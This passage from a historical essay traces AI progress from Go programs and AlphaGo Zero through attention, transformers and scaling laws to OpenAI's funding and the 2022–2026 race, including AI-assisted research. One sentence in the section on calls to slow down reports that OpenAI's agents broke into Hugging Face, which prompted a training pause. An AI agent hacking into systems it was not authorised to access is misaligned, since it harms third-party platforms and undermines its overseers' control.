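Pruning also helps less in Go. At best, with alpha–beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the computation by about the square root of the number of legal moves. That is about 6 in chess, which agrees with the Deep Blue team's figure, and about 16 in Go. Searching three plies deeper in the same time would therefore require a computer about 4,000 times faster in Go, compared with about 200 times faster in chess.

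Go positions were also harder to evaluate. A chess program can get a useful estimate by counting pieces, but every stone in Go is worth the same, and whether a group of stones survives may depend on others across the board. Strong players often judge this by eye and can't fully explain how. In 1996 Campbell told Horgan that people were so far ahead at Go that it was "just not interesting". Fifteen years later, Ensmenger still described the best programs as no stronger than an advanced amateur. Chips got faster throughout those years, so the obstacle was the lack of a method for judging positions.

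### AlphaGo and self-play

AlexNet showed in 2012 that a large convolutional network could learn to recognise patterns that nobody could describe in rules. DeepMind, a London company, applied such networks to Go. Its program AlphaGo used one network, trained first on recorded games of strong human players, to suggest promising moves, and another to estimate who would win from a given position. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Experts had thought such a victory was decades away, according to *Deep Blue developer speaks on how to beat Go and crack chess*.

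AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and a single untrained network, which produced both a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program explored possible continuations one at a time. In a simplified form, it chose which move to explore next by calculating

Q + P × √N / (1 + n),

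where Q is the average estimate of the positions reached through that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the program has already explored it, and N is the total for all moves. With invented figures, the choice after 100 explorations might look like this:

| Move | Q | P | n | Q + P × √N / (1 + n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 18 | 0.61 |
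| C | 0.20 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.53 |

Although A looks slightly better so far, the program explores B next because it has explored B much less and may be underestimating it. It spends little time on low-probability moves, so it avoids most of Go's enormous tree. When it finishes, it usually plays the move it explored most.

This search usually produces better moves than the network's first guess, so AlphaGo Zero used the search results to train the network. It played both sides of each game and recorded the proportion of the search spent on each move in every position. It then adjusted the network to predict those proportions and the winner. The improved network guided a better search in the next games, which gave the network better examples. After three days of this *self-play*, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

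In 1950, Shannon suggested a program that would adjust its evaluation function according to the results of its games, but he thought the known methods impractical. The idea needed enough computing power to play millions of games and a network that could represent good judgment.

Self-play also let DeepMind avoid the shortage of labelled data that had held up image recognition. Fei-Fei Li needed 49,000 people to label photographs, but the rules of Go determine who has won, so a computer can label its own games, and DeepMind could in effect turn computing power into data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used in AI, says that most of the training compute for AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, went into simulating games. The two used so much that the group leaves them out of its main estimate of compute growth for the largest models. Including them would lower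 the estimate for the years after about 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year, because later models would be following an unusually high peak.

### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind's founders wanted to build programs that could learn many different tasks, and games were a cheap, safe way for the programs to practise, with a clear score. One founder, Demis Hassabis, had been a chess prodigy and had designed computer games. The founders' reasons were close to Shannon's, but they had a much richer sponsor. Google bought the company in 2014 and gave DeepMind's researchers access to its data centres and later to chips it had designed for neural networks.

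AlphaGo beat Lee less than four years after AlexNet, which fits the technical explanation that progress in Go had been waiting for the right method. But spending had also risen. Some university groups trained networks to suggest Go moves, but they could hardly have paid for AlphaGo Zero's practice games. Google's money probably determined who succeeded and how soon, though more computing power would not have helped without the method.

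### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, who helped develop the theory of learning by trial and error, draws a general conclusion from chess, Go, speech and vision. He argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a task into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a rival method that uses more computation for search or learning overtakes theirs, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers find the lesson bitter because the winning method makes their insights unnecessary. Sutton concludes that they should build in only methods of discovery, not "what we have discovered".

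AlphaGo Zero is Sutton's best example, since it became stronger without learning from human games. The history of speech recognition also broadly supports him, although he dates the victory of statistical methods to DARPA's competition in the 1970s, while most researchers were won over by contests in 1987 and 1988. Deep Blue fits his argument less well. Its search was massive, as he says, but its team had also built thousands of pieces of chess knowledge into its chips and thought this knowledge had made the difference in the rematch.

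Method mattered in Go as well. AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while the version that beat Lee had used 48. Its designers had found a better way to train and combine the parts, so it did not win simply by using more computation. They also built in some human knowledge about patterns by choosing a convolutional network. Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few ideas worth keeping, but researchers still had to work out which ideas those were.

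The main reply to Sutton is that people also decide which problems to work on and what to spend on them. Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess led AI researchers to put too much effort into minimax, which won tournaments but taught them little about intelligence and had few other uses. He quotes John McCarthy's complaint that if geneticists had spent their time racing fruit flies, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". On this view, a method can win by using more computation and still be a poor choice for the field.

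AlphaGo Zero used much more computing power than other programs of its time because Google chose to pay for it. Falling prices cannot explain the difference, since they made computing cheaper for everyone. Sutton's suggestion that computing power simply becomes available is more convincing over decades, when cheaper computers can make up for the lack of a generous sponsor, as they did for Deep Fritz.

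DeLong (2025) asks in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* how far the lesson extends beyond problems that resemble search and learning. Self-play works in Go because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine the winner. There is no comparable rule for checking whether a translation is faithful or an essay is true, so researchers working on language still had to start from what people had written.

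## From translation to large language models, 2014–2022

Researchers who worked on language could not use self-play, and in 2014 their neural networks still translated long sentences poorly. By 2022 they had networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called *large language models*, that could answer questions, write essays and translate. This episode fits Rosenberg's account of high-speed steel better than any other in the history of AI, because each solution exposed the next technical obstacle. But the early steps took a few days on a handful of chips, while the later ones cost so much that OpenAI, which its founders had set up as a charity, turned to investors.

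### One vector for a whole sentence

Statistical translation programs, the descendants of IBM's, had many small parts that engineers tuned separately. In 2013 and 2014 several groups, in universities and at Google, tried to train a single neural network to do the whole job. They mostly used *recurrent* networks, which read one word at a time and update a list of numbers, or *vector*, after each:

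hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the vector after the previous word and f is a function that the network learns. After the last word, a second network wrote the translation from the final vector alone.

That vector had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Cho and colleagues found in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) that such networks did fairly well on short sentences and much worse on long ones. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio guessed that the fixed-length vector was the bottleneck. In one of their examples, such a network correctly translated the start of a long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, but turned "based on his status as a health care worker" into French meaning "based on his state of health".

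Their solution, *attention*, was to keep the vectors for all the words and let the second network consult them again before writing each word of the translation. For the i-th word, it uses a weighted average,

cᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ hⱼ,

where hⱼ is the vector for the j-th word of the original and the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1. A small extra network works out the weights, and training adjusts it along with everything else, so nobody has to mark which English word matches which French one. When the program translated "European Economic Area", it gave most weight to "Area" as it wrote *zone*, then worked backwards through the other two words.

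The team measured quality with BLEU, an automatic score out of 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation:

| English to French | All sentences | Sentences with no unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a single vector | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| Network with attention | 26.8 | 34.2 |
| The same, trained for longer | 28.5 | 36.2 |
| Moses, a conventional statistical program | 33.3 | 35.6 |

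Attention removed most of the trouble with long sentences. The remaining gap between the columns came largely from limiting the vocabulary to 30,000 words in each language. Later programs avoided this limit by splitting rare words into pieces.

Little of this depended on money. Bahdanau was at a university in Bremen and the other two were in Montreal, where Bengio had belonged to the Canadian programme that supported neural networks while they were unpopular. Each network took about five days to train. Much of the training text came from the European Parliament and the United Nations, which had paid translators for their own purposes. Google had far more computers and built a single-vector network the same year, but the university group removed the bottleneck.

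### Reading all the words at once

Attention still relied on recurrent networks, which had a second weakness. A computer can't calculate the vector for the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, so most of a graphics chip's processors sit idle. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) called this the "fundamental constraint" and removed it by dropping recurrence. Their design, the *transformer*, calculates each word's vector using the vectors of all the other words directly, and the chip can process every word at the same time.

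The network multiplies each word's vector by three tables of learned numbers to produce a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. Roughly, the query describes what the word is looking for, the key what it offers to other words, and the value the information it passes on. The formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each key. QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The *softmax* turns the resulting scores into weights, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Dividing by √d first keeps the scores small. Otherwise almost all the weight could go to one word, and training would have hardly any slope to follow.

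Suppose that the network reads "the river bank" and is calculating a new vector for "bank", whose query is (1, 2, 0, 1). With invented figures and keys of four numbers, √d is 2:

| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |

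The weighted average of the values is (0.79, 0.12). If the first number stands for water and the second for money, "bank" started evenly balanced between its two meanings and now mostly means the side of a river. If the text had said "savings" instead, with the same key but a value of (0, 1), the result would have been (0.12, 0.79). The numbers in a real network seldom have such clear meanings, but the example shows how a transformer can use the surrounding words to determine what a word means, as Weaver suggested in 1949.

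Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such calculations side by side in each layer, so that each could follow a different kind of connection. They also added a pattern of numbers to mark each word's position, since a network that takes in all the words at once would otherwise ignore their order. They compared the result with Google's previous translation network:

| Network | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
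|---|---|---|---|
| Google's previous network | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ (German), 1.4 × 10²⁰ (French) |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The small version trained in 12 hours on eight graphics chips, and the large one in three and a half days. The small version did worse than the old network at French translation, so the new design was not better at every size.

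The transformer was also less efficient than a recurrent network on very long passages. The calculation in a layer grows with n²d for a transformer and nd² for a recurrent network, where n is the number of words and d is now the length of each word's vector. With vectors of 512 numbers, a transformer needs about a tenth as much calculation as a recurrent network for a passage of 50 words, but about ten times as much for one of 5,000.

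Other groups had worked on the same bottleneck. DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S both used convolutional networks to process many words at once, although information then had to pass through several layers to get from one word to a distant one. This looks like multiple discovery, as the technical explanation predicts. But all these researchers worked for companies with many parallel chips, and a group without such chips would have had less reason to care about processing words in parallel.

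All eight members of the transformer team did the work at Google, which ran a translation service and a search engine and so had an obvious use for more efficient ways of processing text. The team's own reasons were technical. The design needed less calculation, ran more of it in parallel, and shortened the paths between distant words. Google let the team publish the design in full, and its rivals used it too.

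### Text that needs no labels

Translation networks learned from pairs of sentences, each of which someone had to translate. The standard English–German collection contained about 4.5 million pairs. In 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a much larger body of untranslated text might help, but they did not try it. In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and was now at OpenAI, told colleagues that learning without labels was still unsolved and that they were "doing pretty badly with language".

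The solution was an old task that needs no labels, IBM's prediction of the next word. From 2018 OpenAI trained transformers to do it, with a much longer stretch of text to go on than IBM's two words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, mostly used passages of 1,024 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training lowers the average *loss*,

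loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave "lease" a probability of 0.05 after "sign the", the loss is 3.0. If it learns to give 0.10, the loss falls to 2.3.

A network can lower its loss a little by learning which words are common, and further by learning grammar. To improve beyond that, it has to use more of what the text contains. For example, it can predict the next word of "The capital of France is" much better if it has stored the answer in some form. This is why learning to predict the next word can help a network with other tasks. Kaplan and colleagues found that as their networks got better at predicting web pages, they got correspondingly better at predicting books and Wikipedia, which they had not been trained on.

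The web pages came from links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and other users had voted for. They did this without pay and with no thought of AI. The collection had about 16 billion words, nearly 50 times as many as Bahdanau's team had used. Nobody had been waiting for a machine to process these pages, so the research didn't begin as a way to clear a backlog.

In December 2018 Sam Altman, who was running OpenAI, wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that he hoped language models would produce short stories and a good "dialogue bot" within a year. He also hoped this kind of learning would lead to models that could "do hard things". These goals came more from research interests than from customer demand, but the founders had started OpenAI because they were afraid of Google.

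### OpenAI and the price of experiments

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would certainly develop AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released largely through a lawsuit between the two men. Altman proposed a non-profit so that the technology would belong to the world. They announced OpenAI that December. Musk insisted on promising $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others.

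The emails show how closely rivalry and idealism went together. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make large offers to everyone he had hired, and he asked to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that they must get the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". Even OpenAI's openness was partly a way to compete. In January 2016, Sutskever advised that sharing all their research was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI.

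At first OpenAI's leaders did not think computing power was the main obstacle. Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that they lacked key ideas and that large clusters of computers played "a less important role". Emails in OpenAI (2024), *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, show that by June 2017 he had changed his mind and thought 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He gave a technical reason. Earlier, a large cluster could run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single one, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and the smallest cluster that could compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

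In July he asked for 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600. The 5,000 chips would cost about $12 million to buy and $5–6 million a year to run, and he warned that the hardware budget would have to grow exponentially. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. "Increased funding needs will come lockstep with increased magnitude of results," he wrote. Meanwhile, Musk shared an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, as possibly another reason to change course.

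The founders agreed they needed a company that could take investment, but disagreed about who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive with a majority of the shares. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. In January, Greg Brockman, another founder, had told him that the people they approached had some interest in donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. In December 2018, Musk warned them that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

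In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company, controlled by the charity, that capped investors' profits. Microsoft became its main backer. Fortune (2025) explains that Microsoft and others were willing to invest billions of dollars for a return, but not to donate them. In 2016 Microsoft had already offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. The draft terms referred to speeding up deep learning on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft wanted customers for its computers, much as IBM had when it took up speech recognition.

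OpenAI chose which emails to publish in 2024, while Musk was suing it for abandoning its charitable purpose, so it had a strong reason to stress the need for money. But Musk also accepted, in a court filing that OpenAI quotes in *The truth Elon left out*, that by 2017 the founders feared AGI would need more money than a charity could raise.

The prospect of profit was a motive as well as need. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman admitted to the others that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" influence their decisions. Two months later Brockman wrote in a private note that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that saying so would be a lie if they changed the structure three months afterwards (cited in a ruling quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). The trial did not settle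 which motive was stronger. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission (Michigan Public, 2026).

### What scaling laws predict

Once raw text was plentiful, builders could keep making networks larger, and they wanted to know what they would get for the expense. At OpenAI, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion *parameters*, or adjustable numbers. With enough text, the loss followed a simple curve:

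L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters. A formula of this kind is a *scaling law*. This one predicts that going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss from about 2.38 to 1.99, which means that the network typically gives the right token a probability of 14 percent instead of 9. The shape of the network mattered much less. The team could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 and alter the loss by only a few percent.

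A second law related the loss to compute, assuming the builder divided the compute well between a larger network and more text. The loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. Progress was predictable, but each further step would require far more compute than the last.

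The total is roughly C = 6ND, where D is the number of tokens and the 6 is the same 3 × 2 as in the estimate for AlexNet. A builder with a fixed budget must therefore choose between size and text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks at DeepMind and found that size and text should grow equally:

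| Increase in compute | Kaplan: size | Kaplan: text | Hoffmann: size | Hoffmann: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.5 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |

Their formula has a separate term for each shortage:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will say next. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. If one of these two terms is much larger than the other, shrinking the smaller one reduces the loss very little, which is an example of Rosenberg's imbalance between the parts of a system.

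The two teams disagreed partly because they trained their networks differently. Networks learn best if the corrections get smaller towards the end of training, and Kaplan's team used the same timetable for shrinking them in every run. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this made short runs look worse than necessary, and so made extra text look less valuable. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the difference to Kaplan's team using small networks and not counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

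Hoffmann's team tested their result on a real budget. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used 5.76 × 10²³ operations. Their finding works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and the best N for that budget is about 69 billion. They trained a model called Chinchilla close to that size:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
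| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat all the others on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher. Other researchers have since confirmed that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), although the best ratio depends on the quality of the text.

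The result made text the scarce component again, and Hoffmann and colleagues expected large, high-quality collections to play a key role in further growth. It also mattered to anyone selling the models, since a network a quarter of the size costs about a quarter as much to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that builders now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This wastes compute in training but saves it every time somebody uses the model, so builders are designing these models to keep customers' bills down rather than to reach the lowest possible loss.

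### How a forecast attracts money

Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so forecasts from small experiments are very valuable to their funders. Hoffmann's team predicted the best model size for Gopher's compute budget from runs that used at most about a two-hundredth as much compute. Such predictions make it less risky to fund a larger model, and when that model performs about as well as expected, it is easier to get funding for an even bigger one. Hoffmann and colleagues write that Kaplan's work led researchers to train larger and larger models because they expected them to perform better.

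Money can make only part of the forecast come true. It can ensure that somebody builds the larger model, but not that the loss falls. If the loss had stopped falling at 10 billion parameters, investors' faith would not have lowered it further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a scaling law describes the measured range and is not a universal theorem. The loop therefore depends on the loss continuing to fall with scale, which nobody chose, as well as on people willing to bet that it will.

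Companies also followed the forecast where it was wrong. After Kaplan's paper, they built models of up to 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they could have trained smaller, better models. Several rich laboratories wasted compute this way for two years, which a shared belief about what to buy could easily cause but a purely technical process would not.

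OpenAI turned to investors ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published the formula in January 2020, so the formula did not start the loop. Sutskever had already argued in 2017 that results would grow with spending, based on a few years' experience and a video-game program that kept improving as he added processors. The formula gave later sponsors a more exact version of what OpenAI's leaders already believed.

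### How far the chain was technical

The first two steps are the best evidence for the technical explanation in the history of AI so far. In both cases, researchers identified the obstacle and removed it, and results improved immediately. Many universities could have afforded the computers they used. Learning from raw text also solved a problem that researchers had already recognised, although it relied on billions of words that people had put on the web for other reasons.

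Technical problem-solving only partly explains scaling. Gopher used about 25,000 times as much compute as the larger transformer of 2017. Chips improved far less than that over the same period, so most of the increase came from companies buying more of them and running them for longer. The technical facts explain why size was worth paying for, but not why anyone paid so much so soon. Fear of Google, the hope of profit and the wish to build AGI explain that much better. Still, the demand for money had a technical origin, because Sutskever began asking for it when researchers learned to spread one experiment over many chips.

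Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, doubt that the path was as natural as it looks. They argue that researchers have put so much work into software and skills for neural networks that a rival method would be very hard to develop, whatever its merits. Transformers have also replaced convolutional networks in much of image recognition, although convolutional networks do about as well when given some of the same engineering improvements. On this view, transformers succeeded partly because so many researchers worked on them.

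That is more convincing for images than for text. When Kaplan and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same web pages, the networks predicted the early words of a passage as well as transformers did, but the later words less well. The team had put more effort into its transformers, so the comparison may overstate their advantage. But the recurrent networks' weakness on long passages was the same one that had led Bahdanau and colleagues to invent attention.

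## Competition between companies and AI-assisted research, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months many millions of people had talked to a large language model for the first time. OpenAI's researchers had trained an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold informative conversations and given it a simple web page, without inventing a new kind of network. ChatGPT's effect on OpenAI's rivals was much easier to see than the progress it represented. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay on AI-assisted research, uses it as an example of progress that is hard to measure, since better conversation and better interfaces are difficult to quantify.

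### The response to ChatGPT

Google's researchers had invented the transformer, and in 2021 the company announced a conversational model called LaMDA but did not release it widely. In December 2022 its managers declared a "code red". Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. It already had the people, the method and the chips before ChatGPT appeared, so fear of a rival is the most likely reason it moved so quickly at that point.

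In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI. Later that year Amazon promised up to $4 billion to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. Google promised Anthropic up to $2 billion, although Anthropic's models competed with Google's. All three investors rent out computing power, one of an AI company's largest expenses, so they could expect some of the money to come back as sales.

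AI also had many users by 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that nearly 53 percent of the population had adopted generative AI, which produces text, pictures and other material, within three years. Companies' worldwide investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 to $581.7 billion, according to AI to ROI's *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*, a summary of the survey. Private investment made up $344.7 billion of this, and about half of that went to generative AI companies.

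Unlike in many earlier cases, the demand here came from identifiable buyers at a known time. But demand for chatbots became visible only after OpenAI had released one, so it can explain why investment grew so fast after 2022 but not the research that made ChatGPT possible.

### China's developers

Money alone did not determine results, since American models were not far ahead of Chinese ones despite much greater private investment. Whittaker, in *AI and the Economy*, reports from the Stanford survey that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China. According to AI to ROI, American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of the rankings several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percentage points.

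The investment figures exaggerate the difference in resources, because they leave out government funding and what large Chinese companies spend from their own revenue. Chinese developers could also build on what American ones had published or shown to be possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the details of its training. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by a hedge fund, released a similar model called R1, despite American export rules that kept the best chips out of China. DeepSeek published its method and made the model *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run it.

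DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's o1 that the approach worked, so R1 was not an independent discovery. But DeepSeek caught up within months despite having less money and fewer good chips, so the technology would probably not have arrived much later if OpenAI had failed. DeepSeek also published its method, which made it easier for others to follow.

### Companies and the direction of research

Companies' share of AI research had been growing long before ChatGPT. University researchers built AlexNet in 2012 and introduced attention in 2014, but the transformer, GPT-3 and Chinchilla came from companies. The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* considers whether this shift has made the field less varied. It describes a study in which Joel Klinger and colleagues measured the range of topics in about 100,000 AI papers from a large online repository.

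In 2020, 20 percent of these papers had at least one author from a company. Companies' share was higher in Birhane and colleagues' sample of highly cited papers. Klinger's team found that companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities, even after allowing for the number of papers each produced. Companies concentrated on neural networks that need a lot of computing and on uses such as search and advertising, and paid less attention to health and to AI's effects on society. Other researchers cited companies' papers more often.

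The range of topics across the field grew from the late 2000s, then stopped growing in the mid-2010s and began to shrink slightly, even though researchers were publishing many more papers. The OECD essay gives two economic reasons for this: an established method's popularity attracts still more researchers to it, and researchers compete for benchmark scores. These reasons resemble the arguments of Fishman and Hancox-Li and of Koch and Peterson.

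The narrowing began several years before ChatGPT, so the race that followed its release can't have started it. AlexNet's success is a better explanation, because it gave both university researchers and companies a reason to take up the same method. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, studied a narrower range of topics than their size would suggest. These universities also worked closely with companies, which may have influenced what they studied. The study could not establish whether companies caused the narrowing, and researchers may simply have been abandoning ideas that did not work.

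The race probably had a clearer effect on what companies publish. In 2017 Google let its researchers publish the transformer in full. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up its research, but removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition therefore speeds up research by bringing in money, but also slows it down by making companies keep their methods secret, so that rivals have to repeat the same work.

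### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was speeding up the company's research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers at the same time and called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for companies to coordinate the pace of development, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

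In November Pachocki published a graph of how the text-prediction loss of OpenAI's models had fallen since GPT-3.5. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, a measurement that had earlier encouraged them to build larger models. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, who had helped discover the scaling laws at OpenAI in 2020 and was now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own graph in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

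Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measurements but thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could therefore keep its loss above an agreed floor and still make its models much more capable.

Any of these companies could slow down alone. Their leaders' preference for common limits is good evidence that they feel pressure from rivals, since a company would not need an agreement to stop doing something that had no competitive value. It is weaker evidence of how strong that pressure is, because blaming a race makes a company's choices look less voluntary, and common limits could help the companies now ahead keep their position.

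In July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI unilaterally paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It then restricted its advanced Astra model because of possible hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published that September, reports that over the next week the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but computing for other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the loss. By those figures, the total fell by only about 2 percent.

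OpenAI concluded that when a restriction frees up computing power, researchers will naturally find other uses for it. This is close to what Hughes meant by technological momentum. Once a company has bought chips and hired people to use them, a rule against one project mostly shifts those resources to another.

### Using AI to build AI

AI companies now hand part of their research to *agents*, programs in which a language model works through a task step by step, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. This is a literal case of technological momentum, because one round of research produces tools that help carry out the next.

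OpenAI published new figures on 18 November 2026 in a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), and the subtitle "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October results, which the table compares with earlier ones:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed unaided that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
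| Tasks completed unaided that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Value of agents used per day, median researcher | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Value of agents used per day, researcher at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

The dollar figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own cost of running the agents. The figures rose partly because researchers switched to more expensive models. The success rates could have risen even if the agents hadn't improved, because researchers may have learned which tasks to give them.

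Success also varied widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers also complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

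The Rundown AI also reports that Anthropic's Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The figure depends partly on Claude's own ratings, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

Agents have already removed one small bottleneck. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. In OpenAI's September report, these teams said attendance had fallen, and one had stopped the sessions and was using the time to improve other systems. OpenAI expected the tasks that agents do worst to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main obstacles. Lathes similarly became an obstacle after Taylor's high-speed steel made faster cutting possible.

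### How much faster is research?

More code and more completed tasks don't necessarily mean better models. METR tried to measure the models' improvement directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on a combined measure of many benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If that is right, Anthropic would have improved its models at only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

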